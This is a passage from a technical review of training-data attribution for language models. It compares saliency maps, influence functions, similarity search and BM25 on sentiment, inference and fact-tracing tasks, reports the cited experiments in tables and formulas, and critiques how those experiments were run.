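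MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must have a roughly proportional effect on the result. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying technique, modifies the training procedure to make it smooth, so MAGIC cannot be used on just any existing model. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing the derivative takes about as much compute as the training run itself. One computation scores every training example, but only for one test input, so explaining 50 predictions would take roughly as much compute as 50 training runs. That may be practical for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large language model.

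## Do influential examples show something that highlighted words miss?

Han and colleagues were the first in language processing to compare saliency maps with influential training examples. They hypothesized that highlighting suits tasks in which single words decide the answer, such as sentiment analysis, but fails on tasks such as inference, where the answer depends on how words relate to one another. They argued that because a saliency map scores words one at a time, it "will necessarily fail" to explain predictions that require reasoning.

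If they are right, the two kinds of explanation should agree on sentiment and disagree on inference. Han and colleagues tested this on their two BERT classifiers. The sentiment classifier labeled 89.6% of 872 held-out sentences correctly, and they picked 50 of these sentences at random as test inputs. The inference classifier chose between entailment and non-entailment, and labeled 84.6% of held-out MNLI pairs correctly. For its test inputs, they used 30 HANS pairs that covered all 30 of the dataset's templates. They computed the word scores as gradient times input.

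### Two consistency checks

In the first check, Han and colleagues picked the words in each test input with the most positive, the median and the most negative saliency scores. For each word, they collected the training examples that contained it and had the label the model had predicted. They left out examples with the other label because a word's effect there is indirect. They then averaged the influence scores of the top 10%, 20% and 50% of the collected examples, and of all of them. On sentiment, the training examples that contained the most positive word generally had the highest influence, while on inference the trend was reversed.

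In the second check, they deleted one of the three words from the test input, recomputed all the influence scores, and counted how many of the top training examples remained among the top. The top 0.1% of 10,000 examples is ten examples, and the top 1% is a hundred.

| Deleted word | Sentiment, top 10 | Sentiment, top 100 | Inference, top 10 | Inference, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 65.2% | 72.0% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
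| Median | 84.2% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| Most negative | 75.6% | 82.4% | 33.0% | 40.9% |

Deleting the word that most supports a prediction should change the list of influential examples most, because it removes the model's main reason for its answer. This happened on the sentiment task. On the inference task, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list more, even though this should only have made the model more confident. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods agree on sentiment but not on inference.

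The inference figures show more agreement than that. On both tasks, deleting the median word changed the list of influential examples least. The gap was wide on inference, where about eight of the top ten examples stayed in place after the median word was deleted, compared with three to five after either extreme word was deleted. So the saliency scores picked out words on which the influence list depended. The two methods disagreed about which of the two extreme words mattered more, so the sizes of the saliency scores look more trustworthy here than their signs.

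Changed predictions might account for much of the low overlap. With two labels, explaining the other label reverses the ranking, so the top ten before and after a change of prediction would have nothing in common. The average overlap would be 33%, the figure in the table, if deleting the most negative word changed the prediction for 20 of the 30 HANS pairs, the new scores explained the new prediction, and the list stayed the same for the other 10 pairs. Han and colleagues don't report how often deletions changed the prediction or how they affected the model's confidence. Those numbers would also have tested the saliency maps directly, by showing whether a word with a negative score counted against the prediction.

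The overlap rates also lack a baseline. The lists for two unrelated test inputs may overlap heavily too. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) examined a subset of SST-2's training examples and found that the same two were the most influential for almost every test input. If a few examples top most lists, part of any overlap is unrelated to the deleted word.

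### The same question in a bag-of-words model

A bag-of-words model is simple enough to show why the two kinds of explanation tend to agree on sentiment, and why they don't have to. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text, and ignores their order. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove a result for models that end in a linear layer, which covers this one. It requires a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights and training that has reached a point where all slopes are zero. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the weight of word $w$ is then

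$$\theta_w = \sum_{i\,:\,w \in x_i} \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{y_i\, m_i}{2\lambda n}$$

Here $m_i$ is the misfit of training example $i$, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to its label. Every training text that contains the word adds its own $\alpha_i$ to the word's weight, so the model's score for a test input is a double sum:

$$\sum_{w \in x_{\text{test}}} \theta_w \;=\; \sum_{w \in x_{\text{test}}}\;\sum_{i\,:\,w \in x_i} \alpha_i$$

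The saliency map and the list of training examples are the column totals and row totals of the same table of terms, which has one column per word and one row per training example. Each column total is $\theta_w$, which equals gradient times input up to a factor shared by all words of the text. Each row total is $\alpha_i$ times the number of words that training example $i$ has in common with the test input.

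Suppose the test review contains "dull", "plot" and "drama", and the model labels it negative. In the invented table below, a positive number means a push towards that label.

| Training reviews | Number | "dull" | "plot" | "drama" | Total per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with "dull" | 40 | +0.05 each | – | – | +0.05 |
| Negative, with "plot" and "drama" | 1 | – | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
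| Positive, with "plot" | 5 | – | −0.05 each | – | −0.05 |
| Positive, with "drama" | 5 | – | – | −0.05 each | −0.05 |
| *Word's total* | | *+2.00* | *+0.05* | *+0.05* | |

"Dull" has by far the highest word score because 40 reviews each add a little to it. But the training review with the largest contribution doesn't contain "dull". It ranks first because it shares two words with the test input and the model fits it badly, perhaps because some of its other words are more positive.

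Both explanations are exact here because the columns and the rows each add up to the model's score of 2.10. The first consistency check would still count them as disagreeing, since negative reviews with "dull" contribute 0.05 on average and the one negative review with "plot" contributes 0.60. On sentiment, however, the two explanations are more likely to agree than disagree. A word gets a large weight only if the training examples that contain it push mostly in one direction, and words like "dull" occur mostly in reviews with one label.

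Influence functions also apply the inverse Hessian, which can make a training example count against a prediction even when it has the predicted label, as happened with Koh and Liang's images of sevens. So the two explanations can disagree even for a model that does not represent relations between words. Their disagreement on the inference task is therefore only weak evidence that such relations caused it.

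### The manager and the secretary

Han and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pair from HANS. The premise is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered "entailment". These are the training pairs that they list as most influential:

| Effect on the prediction | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
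| Supports | "Because you're having fun." | The same sentence | Entailment |
| Supports | Lillian Carter, the president's mother, makes a remark after a visit | "The president's mother visited." | Entailment |
| Supports | "Inverse price caps." | "Inward caps on price." | Entailment |
| Supports | "Do it now, think 'bout it later." | "Don't think about it now, just do it." | Entailment |
| Opposes | "H'm, yes, that might be, said John." | "Yes, that might be the case, said John." | Non-entailment |
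| Opposes | A coalition runs initiatives to raise awareness of personal finance and retirement planning | "Personal finance and retirement planning are initiatives aimed at raising public awareness." | Non-entailment |

In all of these pairs, as in the test input, the premise and hypothesis use largely the same words. In two of them (the fourth supporting pair and the second opposing one), the hypothesis also reorders phrases from the premise, as it does in the test input. But none of the pairs is about managers or secretaries, and none turns a passive sentence into an active one. Han and colleagues suspect that the model relied on word overlap and had not learned how active and passive sentences relate.

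*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) explains why no saliency map of this input could have raised that suspicion. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so even a perfect map of a model that relies on overlap might highlight the whole text. The training pairs come from MNLI, where hypotheses usually contain some new words, so pairs with heavy overlap stand out.

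The suspicion is reasonable, but six training pairs aren't enough to confirm it. The two reordered pairs are equally consistent with a model that has learned something about word order. Some of the six may also rank high for many test inputs. The hypothesis about John is nearly a paraphrase of its premise, yet the pair is labeled non-entailment, so the model probably fits it badly. A poor fit raises an example's influence on every prediction. Changing the test input is a more direct check. The hypothesis "The manager encouraged the secretary" uses the same words but doesn't follow from the premise. A model that also answers "entailment" for that pair has ignored who encouraged whom. This check needs one extra run of the model and no influence scores.

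### Measuring an artefact with a curve

To get beyond single lists, Han and colleagues turned the impression of overlap into a number. For each training pair they computed the overlap rate $o$, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. For each test input they then fitted a curve to the overlap rates and the influence scores $I$ of all the training pairs:

$$o \approx a + b\,I + c\,I^2$$

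They reasoned that if overlap matters to a prediction, it should be common among both the strongest supporting and opposing pairs. The curve would then be U-shaped and $c$ would be positive. For an irrelevant feature, $c$ should be close to zero.

The average coefficient of the squared term was about 0.0033 for the HANS inputs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI inputs. The influence scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 10 is extreme. Overlap rates range from 0 to 1, so at that score the squared term adds about 33 percentage points to a training pair's overlap rate for a HANS input and 6.5 points for an MNLI input, relative to a pair with a score of zero. Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap for natural sentences than for the artificial ones.

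The MNLI inputs are a useful control because they were tested with the same model and training data as the HANS inputs. If a few badly fitted, high-overlap pairs were at the extremes of every list, they would raise the coefficient for all test inputs. However, the control doesn't exclude an effect of resemblance. Influence depends partly on resemblance, and all HANS inputs have complete overlap, so high-overlap training pairs might have extreme scores because the model represents overlap as a feature of the text, whether or not that feature determines its answer.

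Han and colleagues' own results point in that direction. The average coefficient was 0.00328 for HANS inputs that the model labelled entailment and 0.00330 for those it labelled non-entailment. They take this to mean that the model still recognised the overlap in the second group, but a model that followed the overlap would have answered "entailment" there too. In one of these pairs, the premise is "Since the author introduced the actors, the senators called the tourists" and the hypothesis is "The senators called the tourists". The premise implies the hypothesis, so following the overlap would have given the right answer. The model answered "non-entailment", and the coefficient was still 0.00359.

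The arithmetic also prevents the coefficient from showing the direction of an effect. With two labels, explaining the one the model did not predict only flips the signs of the standardised scores, so $I^2$ and therefore $c$ stay the same. At most, the coefficient measures how strongly overlap is associated with the choice between the two labels.

### Adding a negation

Han and colleagues next tested two competing artefacts, word overlap and negation. They took the HANS pairs labelled entailment and negated each hypothesis, so that "the lawyers saw the professor" became "the lawyers did not see the professor" and the correct label became non-entailment. Negation tends to occur with that label in the training data. They then fitted the same kind of curve for each artefact.

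| Test inputs | Coefficient for word overlap | Coefficient for negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original hypothesis | +0.00305 | −0.00113 |
| Negated hypothesis | +0.00053 | +0.00027 |

For the original inputs, the coefficient for negation was negative because training pairs with a negation tended to be the least influential. Negating the hypothesis made this coefficient slightly positive and cut the coefficient for overlap by more than 80%. Han and colleagues interpret this as two artefacts competing to determine the prediction.

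A simpler account is that the edit removed much of the overlap. The premise in the example is "The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers". It contains all five words of the original hypothesis but only four of the seven words of the negated one ("did", "not" and "see" are new). This drop in the overlap rate from 100% to 57% could by itself make high-overlap training pairs less influential. Testing a hypothesis such as "the lawyers did indeed see the professor" would distinguish the two accounts, because it has the same overlap rate without the negation. The rise in the negation coefficient is better evidence that the model used the negation, although a value of 0.00027 is small.

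Han and colleagues call the presence of an artefact in the most influential examples a necessary but not sufficient condition for concluding that the model exploited it. It may not even be necessary. In the bag-of-words table, the model depends on "dull" more than on any other word, but the most influential training example doesn't contain it, because the influence is spread across 40 well-fitted reviews. An artefact that the model learned from thousands of ordinary training pairs could be missing from the most influential examples for the same reason.

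*Influence Tuning*, a follow-up by Han and Tsvetkov (2021), makes a better-controlled comparison. It takes training examples with the same label as the test input and splits them by whether they share a spurious attribute with it. If the attribute plays no part in the decision, both groups should have about the same average influence, and the method trains the model to bring the two averages together. Holding the label fixed means that a gap between the groups can't be due to a difference in labels, but someone still has to name the attribute first.

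### One small experiment, one saliency method

The conclusion about inference rests on a small difference. On average over 30 inputs, 46% of the top ten training examples remained after deleting the most positive word and 33% after deleting the most negative word, a difference of 1.3 examples per list. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. If the overlap varied between inputs with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, treating the two averages as independent. The contrast between the tasks could also come from the type of input, because the sentiment inputs were natural sentences and the inference inputs came from templates. The 50 natural MNLI inputs would have allowed a fairer comparison, but Han and colleagues used them only for the artefact measure.

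Fine-tuning the model again might have given different results. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the results of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on HANS pairs that swap subject and object it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. How much a model relies on overlap therefore depends heavily on chance in training, so explanations of one trained model on 30 HANS pairs are weak evidence about BERT in general.

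Gradient times input was also an unlucky choice. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested saliency methods on classifiers whose reasons they knew. They added artificial texts to the training data in which newly invented words determined the label, in amounts that made the dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- *Single word*: one invented word gives away the label.
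- *Word in context*: that word counts only if a second invented word is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: two invented words are always present, and their order determines the label.

Models trained with the added data were almost always right on new texts with the shortcut, while models trained without it were at chance, so the former must have relied on the invented words. The table shows the share of shortcut words that each method ranked at the top for BERT on SST-2, the same kind of model and sentiment data that Han and colleagues used.

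| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, masked text as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Gradient times input missed the decisive word in most texts, even when that word alone determined the prediction. Han and colleagues apply it to the loss and Bastings and colleagues to the model's output, but for a given prediction both versions rank the words identically. The miss rates may not carry over exactly to Han and colleagues' model, because they froze BERT's embeddings. Still, a poor saliency method could explain part of the disagreement on inference, and a comparison with only one such method can't rule that out.

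The ordered-pair result bears on the original hypothesis because the answer depended on a relation between two words, and the length of the gradient identified both words every time. Highlighting can therefore locate the right words even when no single word decides the answer, but it did not show that the answer depended on their order. The same two words would be highlighted whichever came first. Bastings and colleagues list the failure to reveal interactions between words as one of the limits of saliency maps. Overlap in HANS is even harder to show by highlighting, because the relation involves every word of the hypothesis sentence.

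### Later comparisons

Researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of explanation separately, according to *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024). That paper brings them together for examples in a prompt, where a token-level method can point to an example because the examples are part of the input. For training examples, Pezeshkpour and colleagues made the fullest comparison on text. They looked for two known patterns and two new ones in the behaviour of BERT classifiers.

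| Pattern | Highlighted words | Influential examples | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews | Found | Missed | Found |
| Punctuation and words such as "you" in tweets | Found | Missed | Found |
| Word overlap in HANS | Missed | Found | Found |
| Questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" | Missed | Found | Found |

As Han and colleagues predicted, highlighting revealed the patterns that consist of particular words or signs, while influential examples revealed those that consist of a relation or a sentence form. This is the best support for their hypothesis, but it rests on four cases, and the researchers judged some of them by their own impression from reading the examples.

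All 100 test film reviews contained a rating, and replacing it with an extreme one of the opposite kind changed 38% of the predictions, so the model used ratings. Integrated gradients put a number from 1 to 10 among the top five words for 78% of the reviews, while the influential examples did so for none. That zero partly reflects the scoring, which gave every word of an influential review equal importance, so a rating could not stand out from the hundreds of words around it. A reader has much the same difficulty picking out a rating in a long training example.

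The combined method deals with this by highlighting words inside the training examples. One version computes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's embeddings to find the words through which that example affects the prediction. For the film reviews, this raised the success rate to 98%. On 1,000 HANS pairs with lexical overlap, Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked whether the top word in an influential training pair occurred in both of its sentences. It did in 38% to 40% of cases, compared with 32% when all words of the influential pairs counted equally and 17% for a random baseline. Most of the improvement over chance came from the choice of training pairs, and highlighting words inside them added 6 to 8 percentage points.

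Combining the two methods on images shows that a training example can matter for different reasons. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the example of a training photograph of a person and a dog. For a test image of a person, the influential region of the photograph is the person, and for a test image of a dog it is the dog. An influence score alone would rank the photograph high for both test images without showing this difference.

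Influence lists are a poor standard for judging saliency maps. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven fine-tuned language models. They found little agreement between methods that use different sources of information, such as gradients and internal representations. Han and colleagues' removal test covered only large groups of examples, not the top ten. Their consistency checks compare two methods of uncertain accuracy, so a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

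Another objection is that Han and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) raise it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using experiments on images. They trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and trained others without it. When a test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for models that relied on it than for models that did not. When the test image lacked the signal, the influence rankings gave no clear sign of the problem. Saliency maps did no better in that case, and they often highlighted a visible tag even when the model ignored it.

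Influential examples can sometimes reveal a pattern nobody had named, such as questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed this pattern in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they read the most influential training examples for wrong answers, many had the same form as the test question. They then reworded the test questions. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?" should have left every answer as it was, but 10% changed. Changing them to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed. Unlike the X-rays, these test questions contained the pattern. Neither kind of explanation reveals a shortcut to someone who examines only ordinary inputs, on which the shortcut plays no part.

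## Would a plain similarity search find equally good examples?

Finding the training texts most similar to a test input takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require a Hessian. If those texts explain a prediction as well as the ones influence functions select, then influence functions, which take much more computation, need another justification.

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, tested this on BERT classifiers for the two tasks that Han and colleagues had used. Their similarity search represents each example by the vector of 768 numbers that the classifier passes to its final layer. It ranks training examples by how similar their vectors are to the test input's, measured by Euclidean distance, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or their dot product.

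### Removing neighbours and removing influential examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained models on a smaller, 6,920-sentence version of SST-2 and on 10,000 pairs from MNLI. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured the change in the probability of the original prediction.

| Examples removed | Sentiment, 50 | Sentiment, 500 | Inference, 50 | Inference, 500 |
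|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest by cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Normalised influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

On sentiment analysis, similarity and influence perform about equally well. On natural language inference, removing the 500 most influential examples had a larger effect than removing the 500 most similar ones. But removing the 50 most influential had no more effect than removing 50 at random, while removing the 50 most similar had a somewhat larger effect. Fifty is closer to the number of examples that a reader of an explanation sees.

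Pezeshkpour and colleagues give no margins of error for the individual methods. If the changes varied between test inputs with a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap between 0.407 and 0.266 would be less than two standard errors, so the lead on inference is uncertain too. It is also puzzling that the changes are so large, because Han and colleagues measured a drop of only 6 points on sentiment after removing 1,000 of 10,000 examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not discuss this difference. A shortage of one label is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.5, because removing 500 sentences with one label would still leave about 3,000 with that label and 3,500 with the other.

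The influence scores in this test came from the last layer alone. Pezeshkpour and colleagues justify this by the high correlation between last-layer scores and scores from BERT's top five layers. The five-layer version took about five minutes per test input, or six days for all 1,821 sentences in the sentiment test set. The last-layer version took less than 0.01 seconds per input, and similarity took less than 0.0001 seconds. The five-layer version might have done better against similarity in the removal test.

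The comparison on HANS is more informative. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took pairs that the model had wrongly labelled as entailment, presumably because of word overlap. For each one, they measured the overlap between premise and hypothesis in the training pair that each method ranked highest. This overlap averaged 0.43 for plain influence, hardly more than the 0.40 for a random choice, but 0.55 for normalised influence and 0.56 for cosine neighbours. A similarity search therefore exposed this artefact as well as the best influence method did.

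The similarity search worked only with the classifier's own representation, however. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose text encoder not trained on the task, the overlap rate was 0.38. Fine-tuning had evidently made overlap a prominent feature of the classifier's vectors. The neighbours revealed that feature but don't show which training pairs produced it.

### Why badly fitted examples top the plain influence lists

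A likely reason for the weak result of plain influence on HANS is the misfit factor in Koh and Liang's logistic regression, which raises the scores of training examples the model fits poorly. Yeh and colleagues show that influence scores for neural networks combine misfit and similarity in the same way, so a mislabelled example can outrank a well-fitted one that is much more similar to the test input. Unless normalisation corrects for this, a few such examples can top the list for almost any test input.

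Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each SST-2 training sentence as a test input and checked whether each method ranked that same sentence first. Cosine similarity did so for 100% of the sentences, normalised influence for 95.8%, and plain influence for 0.01%, or about one sentence in the whole set.

That result is weaker evidence against influence functions than it seems, because the test favors similar examples and influence scores are not meant to measure similarity. If the model fits a training sentence well and the training data contains many sentences like it, that sentence may have almost no effect on the model's prediction for it, because the model would have learned the same thing from the others. But a list of influential examples that hardly changes from one test input to the next explains any particular prediction poorly, even if every score on it is accurate.

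### Three minimum requirements

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sets minimum requirements for explanations of the form "this is a cat because similar training images were cats". It applies three tests to 14 ranking methods, using image, text and tabular data.

The model randomisation test compares how a method ranks training examples for a trained model and for one with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the method's ranking barely depends on what the model learned. The identical class test requires the top training example to have the label that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two new ones and trained a model to tell those apart. The top example must then come from the same original class as the test input. For example, if cats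 and frogs are merged into one class, the top example for a cat must be another cat.

| Ranking method | Depends on the model | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the inputs | No | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Normalised influence | Yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of the gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

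Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, which is normalised influence without the Hessian. They attribute the failure of plain influence to large gradients, as above. On an image dataset, it selected only the rare images with extremely large gradients.

The two class tests are presented as measures of plausibility. A training example with a different label can move the model towards its prediction, but these tests would still count it as an error. Of the three tests, only randomisation concerns faithfulness, and it is easy to pass. It rules out methods that ignore the model, but a method can depend on the model and still pick the wrong examples.

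### Finding the text that states a fact

One use of training examples is to find where a generative model learned a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) called this fact tracing and built a benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned mT5, Google's multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. The test inputs were facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. A method succeeds if it ranks the training sentences that state the fact near the top.

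Their baseline was BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. In a common version, the score of a text $d$ for a query $q$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \log\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \cdot \frac{f_w}{f_w + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{D})}$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, and $f_w$ how often $w$ occurs in $d$. The logarithm gives rare words more weight: among a million texts, a word found in ten of them gets 11.5 and a word found in half of them 0.7. The fraction rises with each repetition of a word, but by less each time. It is also smaller for texts longer than the average length $\bar{D}$. The constants $k$ and $b$ control these two effects. The formula doesn't use the model, so two models that give the same answer for different reasons would get the same list.

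Akyürek and colleagues scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which counts 1 for a test input if the first text on the list states the fact, 1/2 if the first text to state it is second on the list, and so on. BM25 reached 0.78, similarity of the model's internal representations 0.64, and the best version of TracIn 0.62. The last two had an advantage, because they ranked only a preselected set that was sure to contain the right sentences. Representations from the lowest layer worked best, which suggests that the similarity search, like BM25, was largely matching words.

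BM25 lost its lead when the query and the relevant text used different words. In a synthetic version of the benchmark, where made-up entities appear under several names (such as "entity-3300" and "entity-MMMCCC"), TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. *FASTTRACK* (2024) also reports a large drop for BM25 after paraphrasing. BM25 rewards shared words even when the text contradicts the query. In one example from *FASTTRACK*, the query is about a company that reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, and BM25's first result gives the number as 221 million.

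Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their 8-billion-parameter model and 19.6 million candidate sentences. BM25 again scored higher, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 against 0.365 for TrackStar.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Defenders of influence methods reply that training text can influence a prediction without stating the predicted fact. For example, a passage saying that someone was born in Amsterdam can lead a model to predict that the person's native language is Dutch. A sentence that does state the fact may have had little effect if the model had already learned the fact from other text.

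Chang and colleagues tested this by giving the finished model one more training step on a retrieved text and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. The probability rose by an average of 0.90 percentage points for TrackStar's texts, 0.41 for BM25's, and 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact. This supports the reply, but the test favors TrackStar because its score is computed from the same gradients that drive such a step.

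Retraining is a fairer test. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced an earlier method based on compressed gradients, reports that removing the method's top-ranked texts and retraining lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%. Removing BM25's choices lowered it by 10%, and removing the texts that state the facts lowered it by 12%. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They removed the same number of training examples for every method and compared the retrained models with controls trained with none removed. They chose 50 facts, which are stated in a total of 11,522 training examples.

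| Basis for removing 11,522 examples | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| States one of the facts | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| EK-FAC influence | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC influence, modified loss | 27% | 44 |

EK-FAC, an influence method, found examples that affected the model's predictions much more than those found by BM25, a similarity search, although few of EK-FAC's examples stated the facts. TRAK, another influence method, did much worse than in its own paper, where it combined scores from several models. An influence method is therefore not guaranteed to beat a similarity search.

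Part of the damage was general, since removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC with the modified loss also lowered scores by 15 points on other facts about the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces. The model had learned how to answer that type of question from some of those examples. Google had already trained mT5 on text that included Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may have brought out facts that the model had half learned, which would help explain why the fact-stating examples mattered so little here.

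Yu and colleagues removed that ambiguity by using invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on made-up functions that always return the same value, then asked for those values in a new format. When a single training text described each function, that text was the only possible source of the answer. BM25 ranked it first every time, EK-FAC for 70% of the test inputs, TrackStar for 22% and the plain gradient dot product for 1%. When they added irrelevant texts that imitated the format of the questions, EK-FAC fell to 7% while BM25 stayed at 100%. The reply fails here because the influence methods missed the texts that had changed the model's predictions.

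The cause is the same factor that pushes badly fitted examples to the top. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token of the training text, then

$$\nabla_\theta\left(-\log p\right) = (1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss. Once the model has memorised a text and $p$ is close to 1, this gradient almost vanishes, and so does the text's score. Yu and colleagues therefore used the gradient on the right, which omits the factor $1-p$, and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each text. With both changes, EK-FAC ranked the right text first for 98% of the test inputs, even with the imitations present, which shows that the gradients contained information the standard score had missed.

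BM25 scored perfectly because the functions have unique names, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Similarity of internal representations, which doesn't benefit from those names, ranked the right text first for only 9% of the test inputs, and for none once the imitations were present. Li and colleagues found this kind of search better than influence functions at tracing harmful answers and backdoors, but their tests only required finding any example of the right category. A model's representation of a text seems to capture the kind of text better than the particular fact it contains.

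### How far the rankings agree

The choice between similarity and influence would matter little if both ranked training texts in much the same order. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 similarity with EK-FAC influence on six small language models, using 100 prompts and 100,000 training texts. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 texts on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. When the influence calculation left out the Hessian, the lists shared only about one text, probably because the inverse Hessian discounts common features much as BM25 discounts common words.

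Anders and colleagues propose using BM25, a word-matching search, to preselect candidates and then ranking them by influence score. Grosse and colleagues did the same with a similar search. By Anders and colleagues' own figures, however, BM25's top 20,000 texts included only about 65% of the 100 most influential ones, so a filter that kept a fifth of the data would discard about a third of the most influential texts.

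In a November 2026 paper, Schoenegger and Roth advise against such mixtures. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. Their 12 ranking methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. Methods from different families agreed little, and this was consistent across models.

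Schoenegger and Roth also used a less demanding test of whether one method's scores could predict which of two training texts another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between shared words and embedding models, so no kind of similarity predicted the gradient rankings well. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because they fitted a separate predictor for each test input, and it could learn to reverse a ranking.

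Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different families do equally well in practical tests because they agree on the relative importance of individual examples. The low accuracy between families makes that doubtful. Redundancy is a simpler explanation for ties like the one on sentiment. If many groups of 500 reviews each support a prediction, two methods can pick different groups and cause the same drop. Since Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked examples, their results don't show which family is right when the rankings differ.

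### What similarity can stand in for

BM25 works better than influence functions for finding a training text that states what a model wrote, as long as the wording is close, and it takes seconds on an ordinary processor. When the aim is to spot an artefact such as word overlap, the training examples closest to the input in a fine-tuned classifier's own representation are a reasonable substitute for those found by normalised influence. In controlled pretraining experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 did better than influence scores on some patterns and worse on others.

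A similarity search doesn't show which training examples caused a prediction. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that similarity may be the easiest link for people to grasp, but doesn't indicate that the model relied on the text. In tests of LoRIF, Li and colleagues found that representation similarity retrieved texts that a language model judged more relevant than those LoGra retrieved, but an extra training step on them affected the answer less. Similarity also doesn't show whether an example pushed the model toward its prediction or away from it. A review that closely resembles the test input would rank near the top even if it had the opposite label and so may have pushed the model away.

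*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* labels its retrieved training texts as similar in the model's own representation, without claiming that they influenced the output. An influence list does present its texts as influences, and the invented functions show that this can be wrong even when a word search finds the true source. Running BM25 alongside is a useful check that takes little compute. If it finds a text that plainly contains the answer and the influence list omits that text, the model may have memorised it so well that its gradient has vanished.

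## Can people tell from the examples why the model decided as it did?

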